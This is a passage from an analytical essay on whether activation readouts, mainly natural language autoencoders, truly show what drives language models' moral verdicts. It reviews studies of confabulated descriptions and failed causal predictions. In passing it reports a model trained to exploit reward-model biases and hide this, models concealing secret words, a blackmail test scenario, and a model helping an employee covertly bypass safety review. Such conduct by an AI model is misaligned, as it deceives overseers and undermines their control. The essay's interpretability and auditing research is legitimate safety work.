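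Another experiment avoided this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. Because the edit added neither "odd" nor any particular number, this result is better evidence that the description captured something that affects the choice. However, the behaviour was fragile and apparently did not replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

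The reply rebuts the charge that NLA researchers treat a good reconstruction as proof, and Šekrst and Geld agree that they don't. The reply is less helpful for studying moral reasons. In the medicine case, the themes are theft and a dying child, which anyone can get from the prompt. The match concerns a specific claim about repayment, which a researcher who reads only for themes would discard.

Šekrst and Geld also object that independent checks are missing where people most need them. Nobody can observe whether a model believes it is being tested, or look up the hidden goal of an ordinary commercial model. If an NLA detects more test awareness on artificial prompts, the underlying state might represent only that the prompts are artificial. This objection is weaker for moral verdicts, because the verdict is observable and researchers can alter the activation that precedes it.

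Šekrst and Geld propose editing one clause of a description at a time. If the edit leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the score gives no support for that clause. If it changes, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare its behaviour with the behaviour they would expect from the clause. In the medicine case, they could change "could repay the shop" to "could never repay the shop" and check whether the preference for "justified" weakens.

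Even a positive result from steering with "could never repay" might show only that the model can respond to this consideration, not that repayment influenced its original verdict. Šekrst and Geld point out that this kind of steering may work much like adding a sentence to the prompt, with the model reacting to the new information. Removing the original representation of repayment would be a better test than adding its opposite.

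### Reasons that justify and reasons that move

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Dancy holds that normative and motivating reasons are the same sort of thing. On his view, people use a single notion of a reason to answer two questions: whether there is a reason to do something, and what somebody's reason for doing it was. The child's life may be the right answer to both questions about the medicine, but finding it in both the readout and the reply does not settle either question.

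The Chancellor in the earlier example taxes sugary drinks to help her husband's company. If someone had read her thoughts while she prepared her speech, they would have found thoughts about child obesity that matched the speech. The match would be real, but she would still have introduced the tax to help the company.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Othello to separate motivating reasons from explanatory ones. Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, and the explanatory reason is that he believes she was unfaithful. A motivating reason can therefore be false.

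Checking a readout against the prompt can therefore lead a judge to reject an accurate description of the activation. Suppose the model wrongly represents the shop as having overcharged the family, and this pushes it towards "justified". An accurate readout would mention the overcharging, but a judge who looked for it in the prompt would call it an invention.

Explanatory reasons also include things that nobody would offer as a consideration. If the word "morally" tips the verdict, it helps explain the "yes", but it is not a reason to steal medicine. A readout that found it would therefore get no credit in a comparison with stated reasons.

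### Recognising a reason without acting on it

Normative competence, as Lazar describes it, has an analytical side and a practical (or behavioural) side, and someone can have either without the other. For example, a person can do the right thing by disposition while being terrible at understanding reasons.

An experiment by Lazar's group shows that a model can rank options correctly and then make choices that don't follow the ranking. The researchers built 100 series of seven statements, each more worth choosing than the last, and models agreed with the intended order about 97% of the time. The models then had to choose between these statements and unrelated ones. A better statement should be chosen more often than a worse one, but the best models scored only 70% to 80% on this measure of coherence. Each comparison was repeated just 20 times, so chance probably accounts for some of the shortfall,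 and Lazar doesn't claim that such choices predict behaviour in the real world.

A readout could easily show the recognition without the disposition. In the medicine case, the activation might encode the child's life, the shop's property and later repayment because the model understands the case well, while its "yes" comes from a habit of approving of sympathetic people. Lazar also reports that models are better than people, including philosophers, at identifying the morally relevant features of written cases. If so, those features should appear in the activations almost regardless of what the verdict depends on. So the better a model is at recognising reasons, the weaker a match is as evidence of which ones its verdict depends on.

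Lazar looks for that evidence in coherence across cases. Current models can easily produce ad hoc justifications for any side of a problem, but if their judgments have to fit together, we can be more confident that the justifications reflect what produces the judgments. If repayment makes a model judge a theft more acceptable, then being able to replace a neighbour's ladder should make it judge taking the ladder in an emergency more acceptable too. A researcher can test this prediction from the verdicts alone, and a readout would then help to show whether the same representation is present in both cases.

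### Why a failed match is ambiguous

If the model gives later repayment as a reason but neither readout returns it, the reason may be insincere, meaning only that it did not influence the verdict. Alternatively, the readouts may have missed it, for example by using the wrong layer.

The couplet experiment shows how much the choice of layer can matter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also replaced the activation with the reconstruction from the edited description, instead of adding a vector. This had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6, but in Claude Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse" when they applied the NLA to the layer where earlier researchers had located the planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that their steering of Opus may have been unreliable because the plan mattered more at another layer, was spread across several tokens, or did not survive the reconstruction well.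 Any of these problems could also hide a moral consideration.

An NLA can even miss something that the model has written. In a test where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, the model's written text revealed awareness of the test more often than the NLA descriptions did. This is partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each reply. But descriptions of tokens right next to the written remarks about the test didn't mention it either.

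How much a miss should lower our confidence in a stated reason depends on how often the readout misses reasons that did influence the verdict. Let $q$ be the share of stated reasons that had no influence, $m_0$ the rate at which the readout misses these, and $m_1$ the rate at which it misses operative ones. After a miss, the probability that the reason had no influence is

$$\frac{q\,m_0}{q\,m_0 + (1-q)\,m_1}$$

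Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of stated reasons had no influence on the judgement and that the readout misses 90% of these. If it also misses 60% of the reasons that did have influence, a miss raises the probability that a stated reason had no influence from 30% to only 39%. If it misses just 10% of the influential reasons, that probability rises to 79%.

Calculating $m_1$ requires a set of reasons already known to be operative. Researchers could create such reasons by training a model to base its verdicts on a particular consideration. They could then alter the model's representation of that consideration to confirm that the verdicts depend on it, and count how often the readout returns it. The resulting estimate of $m_1$ would probably be too low for ordinary models, because such training may make the consideration unusually prominent in the activations.

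## Do readouts make true claims about the activation?

A readout can miss a reason that influenced the verdict, and it can also report one that the activation never encoded. Several groups have measured how often readouts make false claims, though none of their experiments is about ethics. Nearly all the experiments check claims against the text the model was reading, because nobody has an independent record of what an activation contains. This is a serious limitation for moral readouts. If an NLA's description of the medicine case mentions a pharmacist called Mr Webb, readers can check the prompt and see that it names nobody. But if the description mentions respect for the family's autonomy, they can't tell from the prompt whether the activation encoded that reason.

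### Picking out an activation and ruling out a false claim

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* distinguishes between identifying an activation and helping someone tell a true account of it from a similar false one (discrimination). NLA training rewards only identification, because computing the reconstruction error never involves comparing two accounts of the same activation.

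The study tested both with a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 40 conversations between people and a chatbot. For each conversation, the verbalizer described one activation near the end, and this description counted as the true account. It then went into a lineup with up to eight false accounts. The reconstructor $R$ turned each account $c$ into a vector, and the study scored the account by how closely that vector pointed in the same direction as the real activation $h$:

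$$\text{score}(c) = \cos(R(c), h)$$

The result is the share of false accounts that the true account outscores, so guessing gives 50%.

When the false accounts were descriptions of other conversations, the true account won all 320 comparisons. In a separate retrieval test, the reconstructor matched a description to its activation among all 40 in 95.0% of cases, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

For the discrimination test, another model made one claim in the true account false and kept almost every other word the same. For example, one account included the claim that the user was asking about trademark compliance, and the altered version changed "trademark" to "copyright" and kept the other eight claims. Across 35 conversations, the true account beat the altered version in only 60.2% of comparisons, with a 95% interval of 47.1% to 72.8%, which includes chance. Changing two or four claims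 instead of one made little difference.

The rivals also did as well as the originals in the retrieval test, finding the right activation 94.9% of the time, because a single false claim barely changed the reconstruction. The reconstruction from a true account misses the activation by about 22 degrees. Making one claim false added an average of 0.06 degrees to this error, while substituting the description of another conversation added almost 24. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much as a false claim did.

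The readouts may still carry a weak signal of truth. Replacing a word mechanically, without deliberately making the claim false, gave results between 48% and 51%, below the 60.2% for false claims, but the intervals overlap.

I would not read too much into the exact figure of 60.2%, because the study assumes that the NLA's own description is true.

 

That assumption is doubtful. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked what appears to be the same NLA on other texts and found that the text contradicted or failed to support 92.6% of the NLA's claims. When the original claim was already false, the lineup compared two false claims, and we would expect the original to win 50% of the time. If half of the altered claims were originally true, those must have won about 70% of their comparisons to produce the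 overall 60%. The reconstructor may therefore be somewhat better than 60% at distinguishing true claims from false ones. But it had advantages that a human reader lacks, since it trained alongside the verbalizer and the lineup compared its output with the real activation.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader*, which also audited a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, supports the same conclusion. The audit reversed specific claims one at a time and measured how far each change lowered the reconstruction score, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The descriptions scored 0.84 overall, but only about 2% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. That 2% is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In a related control where the activation definitely encoded a topic, the test detected it only 28% of the time.

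The wrong-case baseline in a dual-lens comparison mainly tests whether a description identifies the right case. A description of the medicine case could beat a description of another moral case every time and still contain an invented remark about autonomy. A stricter test would compare descriptions that differ in only one consideration, such as "respect for the family's autonomy" and "the parents' duty to their child". But if the reconstructor barely responds to the difference between trademark and copyright, it may not respond to this one either. The moral claim is also harder to check by hand, because a reader who doubts the word "copyright" can look at the conversation, but both moral considerations fit the prompt.

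### Training an NLA on false guesses

The warm start could make an NLA's descriptions just repeat Claude's guesses. Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by altering the guesses and keeping the rest of the training the same.

In the first test, which was harmless, Claude ended every guess by declaring, like the Roman senator Cato, that Carthage must be destroyed. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added this sentence to its descriptions, but it disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 rounds of reinforcement learning. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its guesses through metaphors. Only 9% of descriptions mentioned Carthage after 100 rounds, and 0.6% after 200. This is probably because descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and words about Carthage used up space without helping the reconstructor.

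The researchers then asked Claude for guesses that were related to the text but false. When the text advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude claimed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Some of what Claude wrote was still true, and it nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly.

To measure the effect, another Claude model split the NLAs' descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and scored each on whether it was true of the text. The researchers call a true claim "plausible" because it can be true of the text without describing what the model computed.

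| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false guesses ended with almost the same reconstruction accuracy as the ordinary one (an FVE of about 0.7), although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The ordinary NLA's statements also became less plausible as its FVE rose. High reconstruction accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a description is true, as Šekrst and Geld argue on theoretical grounds.

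A mostly false description can still produce a good reconstruction in at least two ways. First, a few true words can supply most of the information the reconstructor uses. The last paragraph of a description usually quotes the end of the text, and an NLA trained on that paragraph alone reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims can vary systematically with the text. If a verbalizer always mentioned Portuguese fishing villages when the text was about textiles, the reconstructor could learn that the villages meant textiles.

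*Train the Model, Not the Reader* found codes of this kind in all five runs with standard training on small artificial NLAs, where the true content of every activation was known. A reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer depended little on the coded wording but still depended on true claims. Anthropic's larger NLAs show little sign of private codes. The Qwen2.5-7B experiment, which used a small model and only 20,000 documents, shows that descriptions with false content can still allow accurate reconstruction, but we can't infer from it how false a large model's descriptions are.

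The Carthage results offer only limited reassurance about ethics. Training removed the remarks because they were the same for every text and so carried no information. But Claude would probably mention respect for autonomy in cases about patients and doctors and not in a recipe. The phrase would then help the reconstructor identify medical dilemmas, and training could therefore keep it even if the model under study never represented autonomy. A judge who compared the description with the prompt would not detect this error. A researcher could train a second NLA on guesses that never mention autonomy and check whether its descriptions still do. If they did, Claude's guesses could not be the direct source, but the verbalizer's own general knowledge still could be.

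### How common false claims are

Lek and colleagues repeated the standard NLA training on three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. A judge model compared each claim in a description with the text up to the activation and labelled it supported, contradicted or unsupported. In the finished NLAs, 77.8% to 83.7% of claims were contradicted or unsupported, compared with 76.3% to 92.6% in four NLAs that Anthropic had released.

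They also combined the rate of such claims and the number of writing defects into one index, which rose with FVE during training (correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 for the three models). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their training runs, so the increase may depend on the model or the judging method.

The descriptions still contained a good deal of real information. Lek and colleagues gave another model a description and a question about the original text, then replaced the description with one from a very similar text that had the opposite answer. For example, one text might say that Alice lent Bob a book, and the other that Bob lent it to Alice. After a few hundred rounds of training, the right answer was roughly 3 to 11 times as probable with the matching description as with the replacement. An equivalent test in ethics would check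 whether a readout distinguishes a parent stealing for a child from a child stealing for a parent.

Some claims that the text doesn't support may still be true of the activation. One example is "rabbit" in the carrot couplet, which a judge who saw only the first line could reasonably reject. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their measures test whether the text supports a description, not how well the description captures the model's internal computation. Respect for autonomy would count as unsupported whether the verbalizer had invented it or the model had represented it.

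### False names and a reward for checking them

The easiest false claims to find are wrong names. In one of Lek and colleagues' examples, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the NLA's description gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's themes are true more often than claims about names or details. For a passage on Korean historical records, their NLA's description included the name of a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

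An informal experiment on Qwen 3.6-27B tested how these names affect reconstruction. The researcher trained an NLA in the usual way, and its FVE rose from 0.185 to 0.413. A judge model found that the text did not support about 90% of the specific claims, such as names, numbers and quotations. When the researcher replaced these specifics with others of the same type, such as Bing Maps with a payment service, FVE fell by 0.219. Keeping the specifics but replacing the topics and style lowered it by only 0.072. The difference was larger on Anthropic's released NLAs. The reconstructor therefore got much of its information from details that were mostly false.

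This result may differ from the audit, in which changing a specific claim hardly ever mattered, because the audit changed one claim at a time, while this experiment replaced all the specifics at once. A wrong name can also help the reconstructor by conveying the topic. "Bing Maps" indicates that the text is about maps and software, even if the text mentions a different map service. Gellell and Ellzell sound a little like Grizzell, so they might also help it reconstruct the activation.

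To discourage wrong names, the researcher added a term to the training reward:

$$g = \frac{\text{names and numbers in the description that appear in the text}}{\text{all names and numbers in the description}}$$

If a description mentions Jake and the number 17, and only Jake appears in the text, $g$ is 0.5. After 800 further rounds of training, $g$ rose from 0.124 to 0.417 on new texts, while FVE barely changed, from 0.413 to 0.419. Judge models preferred the new descriptions in 83.6% of comparisons. They had preferred descriptions from after the usual training to those from before it only 54.5% of the time, which is close to chance.

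This result is encouraging because it suggests that a good reconstruction does not require wrong names. But even after the extra training, more than half of the names and numbers in the descriptions did not appear in the text. The check looks for exact matches, so it rejects a correct name that is spelled differently and accepts a correct name in a false sentence, such as "Jake died" when the text said that Jake had recovered. The experiment also covers only one model.

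The reward covers only names and numbers, so it doesn't apply to moral considerations such as respect for autonomy. Extending it to them could make the readout worse. A verbalizer rewarded for mentioning considerations found in the prompt would learn to repeat the theft and the dying child and to omit anything the model had added itself. The main reason to read the activation instead of the prompt is to find what the model added.

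### Rewarding partial information

Lek and colleagues changed the reward in a way that doesn't require checking the text. They noticed that the usual reward can ignore informative descriptions. Activations in this setting have length 1, and if $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that could have led to description $z$, the lowest expected error a reconstructor can achieve is

$$2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

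Suppose there are four equally likely activations, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their average is zero, so without a description the best expected error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out the last two, but the remaining two also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbalizer gets no reward for this information. Similarly, if strong approval and strong disapproval of a theft pointed in opposite directions, describing the model only as having a strong view might earn no reward, even though this would rule out indifference.

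Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and trains it to remove the noise. In the example, a noisy copy of (1, 0) might be roughly as close to (0, 1) as to (1, 0). The word "horizontal" lets the reconstructor identify the original, so training now rewards the verbalizer for including it.

On all three models, Flow-NLA produced fewer unsupported or contradicted claims than the standard training, with about the same amount of useful information.

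| Model | Standard NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The improvement is consistent, but most claims still fail the check. Lek and colleagues say their reward doesn't guarantee that descriptions are supported by the text or faithful to the model's computation. Like the usual reward, it favours whatever makes the activation easier to predict, so it could still favour a phrase about autonomy just because the phrase reliably signals a medical dilemma. But the reward doesn't compare descriptions with the prompt, so it wouldn't penalise a description for including a consideration that the model had really added.

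### Reconstructing the text before answering questions

In AVPO, the two-stage method from Zhao and colleagues, one model reconstructs the source text and another answers questions from the reconstruction. The first model initially learns to reproduce the text word for word. It then writes eight reconstructions of each activation, and Zhao and colleagues train it to prefer those with higher scores over those with lower ones. The score is

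$$0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A$$

where $G$ measures whether the second model can answer a question about the main idea, $D$ does the same for a detail, and $A$ measures how well the names and numbers match those in the source text.

On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, AVPO beat the strongest earlier method by up to 17.1 percentage points on main ideas and 9.3 on details. The gains came from comparing better and worse reconstructions. In a test on a smaller model, training only on the better ones raised the main-idea score from 0.254 to 0.257, while one round of comparisons with the same reward raised it to 0.334. The overlap in names and numbers fell slightly, from 0.232 to 0.228, and fell to 0.201 when the reward covered only main ideas. The $A$ term therefore seems to have limited the decline without making names more accurate.

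Zhao and colleagues also tried the method on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, which were unlike its training data. They compared it with activation oracles, LatentQA and UAV, an earlier method that also answers questions directly from activations. The last column of the table is a judge's score from 0 to 1, and the other columns show the share of cases in each category.

| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Age within two years | Correct sex | Main complaint |
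|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Activation oracle | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| LatentQA | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| AVPO before the comparisons | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| AVPO after four rounds | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Answering without any information | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.11 |

AVPO mostly left names out. It invented far fewer than the other methods, but it almost never gave the right one. It already invented few names before the comparisons began, so the low rate probably comes from splitting the task in two and not from the reward. The comparisons made the readouts more accurate about the patient's main complaint but less accurate about age and sex. By the end, AVPO identified the patient's sex no more often than a model with no information about the patient.

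For many uses, leaving out a name is much better than inventing one, because a reader knows that something is missing. AVPO also makes some invented considerations easier to catch, because it produces intermediate text that a researcher can check, while an activation oracle does not. If the second model answers that the verdict rested on respect for autonomy, but the reconstructed text contains nothing about autonomy, the second model probably supplied the idea itself.

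The check works only on the second step. If the first model writes that the family has a right to make its own decisions, we can't tell from the prompt whether this came from the activation or from the first model's general knowledge. The training also rewards reconstructions for matching the source text, so they are unlikely to include a consideration that the model under study represented but the prompt didn't mention. AVPO may therefore be less likely than an NLA to wrongly include respect for autonomy, but it is also less likely to include it when the activation does encode it.

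## Do readouts reveal what decided the answer?

A readout could be entirely true and still not show what decided the answer. To test whether readouts do show this, researchers need cases where they already know at least part of what produced the output. They have used arithmetic, prompts containing an influence they could remove, and models trained to follow a hidden motive.

### Arithmetic without written working

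An informal study tested three released NLAs, for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers gave the three language models about 900 school competition problems and made them answer immediately, so any intermediate steps had to happen inside the model. An NLA then described the activation at the last position before the answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the description for the model's answer, method and intermediate values.

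One problem was to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The slope is the difference in height divided by the difference in width, which is 14/7, or 2. Gemma answered 2, and the description of its activation included the formula, the fraction 14/7 and the number 2, along with a few stray numbers.

This is a stronger standard than a list of stated moral reasons, because arithmetic restricts the steps between the question and the answer. Anyone who finds this slope by the usual method has to calculate 14 and 7 first. A description with 12/7 would be wrong, or would reveal a mistake that should affect the answer. The steps leading to a moral verdict aren't restricted in this way.

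Still, a description can include a valid way to solve a problem even if the model didn't solve it that way. Gemma correctly answered that an octagon has 20 diagonals, and the description contained the general formula, n(n − 3)/2, but not the intermediate values 5 and 40. Gemma may have memorised the answer and recalled the formula without using it.

The researchers concentrated on the 123 easiest problems, of which Gemma and Llama each solved 45. The results for Qwen were much worse.

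| The description contains | Gemma, correct answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, correct answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, perhaps among others | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer, clearly singled out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least a hint of reasoning that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| A reasonably coherent line of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

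The descriptions were least informative when the models were wrong, which is where explanations are needed most. Across the full set of problems, only two of Gemma's 763 wrong answers had descriptions that explained the mistake reasonably convincingly.

One of these two problems was to find the smallest n such that 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite (not prime). The answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest of them. When the researchers removed this mistake from the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, Gemma answered 6.

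The controls weaken this evidence considerably. Claude Opus guessed the mistake without seeing the description. Gemma made up ten descriptions from the problem and the answer, and mentioned Carmichael numbers in three of them. The researchers also steered the model on 65 problems that seemed like good candidates for correction. Edits to a problem's own description corrected 11 answers, and edits taken from a random other problem corrected 10. Pushing the activation in almost any direction was apparently enough to correct some wrong answers. Editing "could repay the shop" in a description of the medicine case would need the same control, with an edit from an unrelated case.

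The researchers couldn't rule out that the verbalizer infers the problem and the likely answer from the activation, then makes up the steps in between. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write imitation descriptions from the problem alone. The best of ten imitations gave as good a reconstruction as the real description, although a single one usually did worse. An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B gave clearer evidence of invention. Given activations from the problem's text, it wrote convincing solutions that reached the right answer, and did so about as often when Qwen3-8B had got the problem badly wrong. In those cases, the oracle was probably solving the problem itself, which would be an example of the text-inversion problem.

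NLAs may also be too imprecise to capture the details that matter. In a problem about how many cans of soup a dollar buys, the researchers varied the price of a can. All three NLAs had an FVE below 0, meaning that the average activation across these versions was closer to the real activation than the reconstruction was. Gemma's reconstructions changed with the price, so its descriptions contained some information about it. But this much error would make it hard to distinguish two versions of the medicine case that differ only in the medicine's price.

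*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* gives reason to doubt the researchers' suggestion that better reconstruction might fix some of these failures. In its test of Qwen3-8B on 4,913 mathematics problems, a judge checked the descriptions for a plausible technique. Scores rose early in the reinforcement learning and then declined, even though the reconstructions kept improving. A likely reason is that details of the method contribute little to the reconstruction, so longer training replaces them with other information. The judge saw the problem and accepted any plausible technique, so even the early gains don't show that the model used the techniques in the descriptions.

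### Influence that may not have changed the answer

Suppose a user tells the model that most people think a theft is justified, and the model agrees. A readout that mentions public opinion and the word "justified" only repeats the prompt and predicts the reply. It doesn't show whether the model would have answered "wrong" without the user's remark.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, Sood audited two of the smaller released NLAs, for a Qwen and a Gemma model, to answer this question. Most tests used opinion survey questions. Sood asked the model each question once in its original form and once with an added influence, such as a 42-year-old teacher who would choose option C, a survey in which most people chose C, or four earlier questions that all had C as their answer. Sood counted a trial as swayed if the answer changed towards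 the suggested option, which happened in 12% to 23% of trials for Qwen and 6% to 9% for Gemma.

The NLA described the activation at the end of the influenced prompt, and a simple classifier made predictions from the words in the description. The classifier predicted the model's answer almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.98, where guessing gives 0.5. It predicted the direction of the influence with an AUC of 0.81 or 0.92 where Sood could measure that direction. But it predicted whether the influence had changed the answer with an AUC of only 0.58 to 0.60.

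A linear probe is a similar classifier trained on the activations. In the comparisons Sood reports, probes beat the descriptions by 0.06 to 0.28 at predicting whether the answer had changed. On one dataset, a probe using a single dimension of the activation reached 0.765, compared with 0.577 for the description. The activation therefore contained relevant information that the description omitted. But that information might reflect only the model's uncertainty about the question, rather than what influenced its answer, since answers are easier to change when the model is uncertain.

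Sood also tested whether the reconstructor could use such information. Adding a sentence stating that the user's opinion had influenced the model improved the reconstruction no more than adding the opposite statement. Šekrst and Geld would predict this result for a claim about the reason for an answer. But the reconstructor may have ignored the sentence because its style differed from the rest of the description.

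This is one researcher's audit, and some of its results are more favourable to NLAs. On another dataset, in which users stated their opinions before asking a question, the classifier used the descriptions to predict whether the answer had changed, with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.92. That dataset contains only 32 distinct claims, so the classifier may have benefited from similar wording across them. It also looks only at words and pairs of words, so it could miss an explanation that a person would understand. Using a judge model instead may not solve this, because the judge missed an unusual word that Sood had planted in every description of a swayed trial and in no others.

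A similar test in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* used factual multiple-choice questions. Qwen3-8B was given 30 questions with a square next to the correct option, then one with the square next to a wrong option. If it chose the wrong option, the study removed the hint and checked whether the answer changed. A judge then tried to tell from the NLA's description whether the hint had caused the wrong answer. Three changes that helped on most other tests (input from more layers, input from earlier positions and a reward for accurate claims) did not help on this one.

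The paper suggests that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Sood's probe results are evidence against this explanation, although they come from different models and influences. If those results are right, the information is available, but reconstruction training does not reward the verbalizer for mentioning it.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

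If a readout identifies what decided an answer, it should help someone predict how the answer would change with a different prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?*, using unexpected behaviour in conversations, most of them real. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 replies because two parameters were named "max" and "min". When the researchers' system renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 replies.

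Claude Opus 4.8 then saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions it could also consult an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into labelled features. None of these tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The result was the same with predictors from two other companies and with a second model under study.

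The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but didn't connect them. When the edit did change the behaviour, the NLA descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases, according to a judge.

One of the cases is close to ethics. A model helped an employee covertly bypass safety review and legal oversight, and the investigation traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". A readout could mention both boldness and the safety review without showing that the instruction led the model to help.

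All four researchers had helped to develop either NLAs or activation oracles, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result. Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and that more sophisticated behaviour might have clearer internal representations. They still advise treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive at most. One such claim is that a model approved the theft because the family could repay the shop.

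### A planted motive

NLAs did better on the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits supposed flaws in the scoring of its answers, a motive that researchers had planted. They first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford paper that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate, so the model put chocolate in its recipes.

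Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate this model with different sets of tools. Finding the chocolate bias was not enough for an investigation to succeed; it had to establish that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon. According to Anthropic, investigations with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, while those without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading activations.

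According to the paper, NLAs also raised the success rate of auditors who could search all the training data, though Anthropic's summary gives no percentages for auditors with search access. NLAs didn't help auditors who could search only first-stage documents, because searching for "reward model" turned up the fictional paper almost immediately. These auditors did better than those with all the data, who spent most of their time searching data from the second stage.

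The improvement without training data is impressive because the NLA's own training data did not include the fictional paper, but more than five in six of these investigations still failed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also started the NLA from a copy of the model with the planted motive, so the verbalizer already contained information about the paper. Its output might have mentioned reward-model biases because of that information, not because the activation encoded them. Running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku model would help to settle this, since any mention of the biases there couldn't have come from the activations.

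The benchmark also doesn't test what decided a particular reply. The researchers know which motive the training was meant to produce, but after enough of it the model might add chocolate from habit, without representing the scoring system. An auditor could correctly identify the motive and still be wrong about why a given omelette recipe contains chocolate.

### Reading the difference between two activations

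People often explain a moral judgement by comparing cases. They might say that taking the medicine is acceptable if the shop is charging ten times the normal price, but not if it is selling at cost. A single activation contains everything the model represents about a case, most of which the two cases share. Subtracting one activation from the other removes much of what they have in common:

$$\Delta = h_{\text{overpriced}} - h_{\text{at cost}}$$

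NLAs learn to describe whole activations, so they may not be able to describe a difference between activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tested this with word analogies in four models. For example, taking the activation for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" should give "queen". When the study used activations from the words themselves, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the expected word, and they almost never named the subtracted one. For analogies where the added word's activation alone never produced the answer, 77% to 82% of descriptions still named it, so they were evidently based on the combination and not just one of its parts.

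The study then compared models trained to conceal a secret word with the original models. It gave both the same prompt, subtracted the original's activation from the trained model's, and passed the difference to the original's NLA. For most of the secret words, at least one description contained the right word. This worked best at positions before the user's message, where nothing in the conversation could have revealed the word. The verbalizer came from the original model and had not been trained on the secret, so it couldn't have supplied the word from its own training, as the verbalizer in the planted-motive benchmark might have. A few successes are less meaningful, because the NLAs produced "book", and to some extent "song", whatever the secret was.

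Extra training on differences, with a reward for naming the right word, raised the average rate at which Qwen2.5-7B's NLA mentioned new secret words from 9.2% to 35.8%. The rate for Gemma-3-12B rose only slightly, from 5.9% to 10.0%.

A moral outlook is more like a general tendency than a secret word, and NLAs were weaker at detecting general tendencies. The study also used models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports. An agent tried to infer what each model had learned, and its answers were graded from 1 to 5.

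| What the agent had | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens, which combines the logit lens, Patchscopes and steering | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| NLA | 2.67 |
| Only the chance to question both models | 1.80 |

The NLA descriptions usually began with the genre of the text, such as a blog article, and mentioned financial advice only in passing. The agent mistook the recurring genre labels for the main finding. Descriptions of moral cases could lead to the same mistake if they all begin by identifying an ethics question.

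These experiments compare words or models. Comparing two moral cases adds some difficulties. The two prompts have identical activations at every position before the first changed word, so researchers have to measure the difference at a later position. By the end of the prompt, that difference may include the new wording, its moral significance and the change of verdict. If a readout returned "overpriced", researchers would learn only what they had changed. "Exploitation" would be more informative, because it suggests how the model interprets the price.

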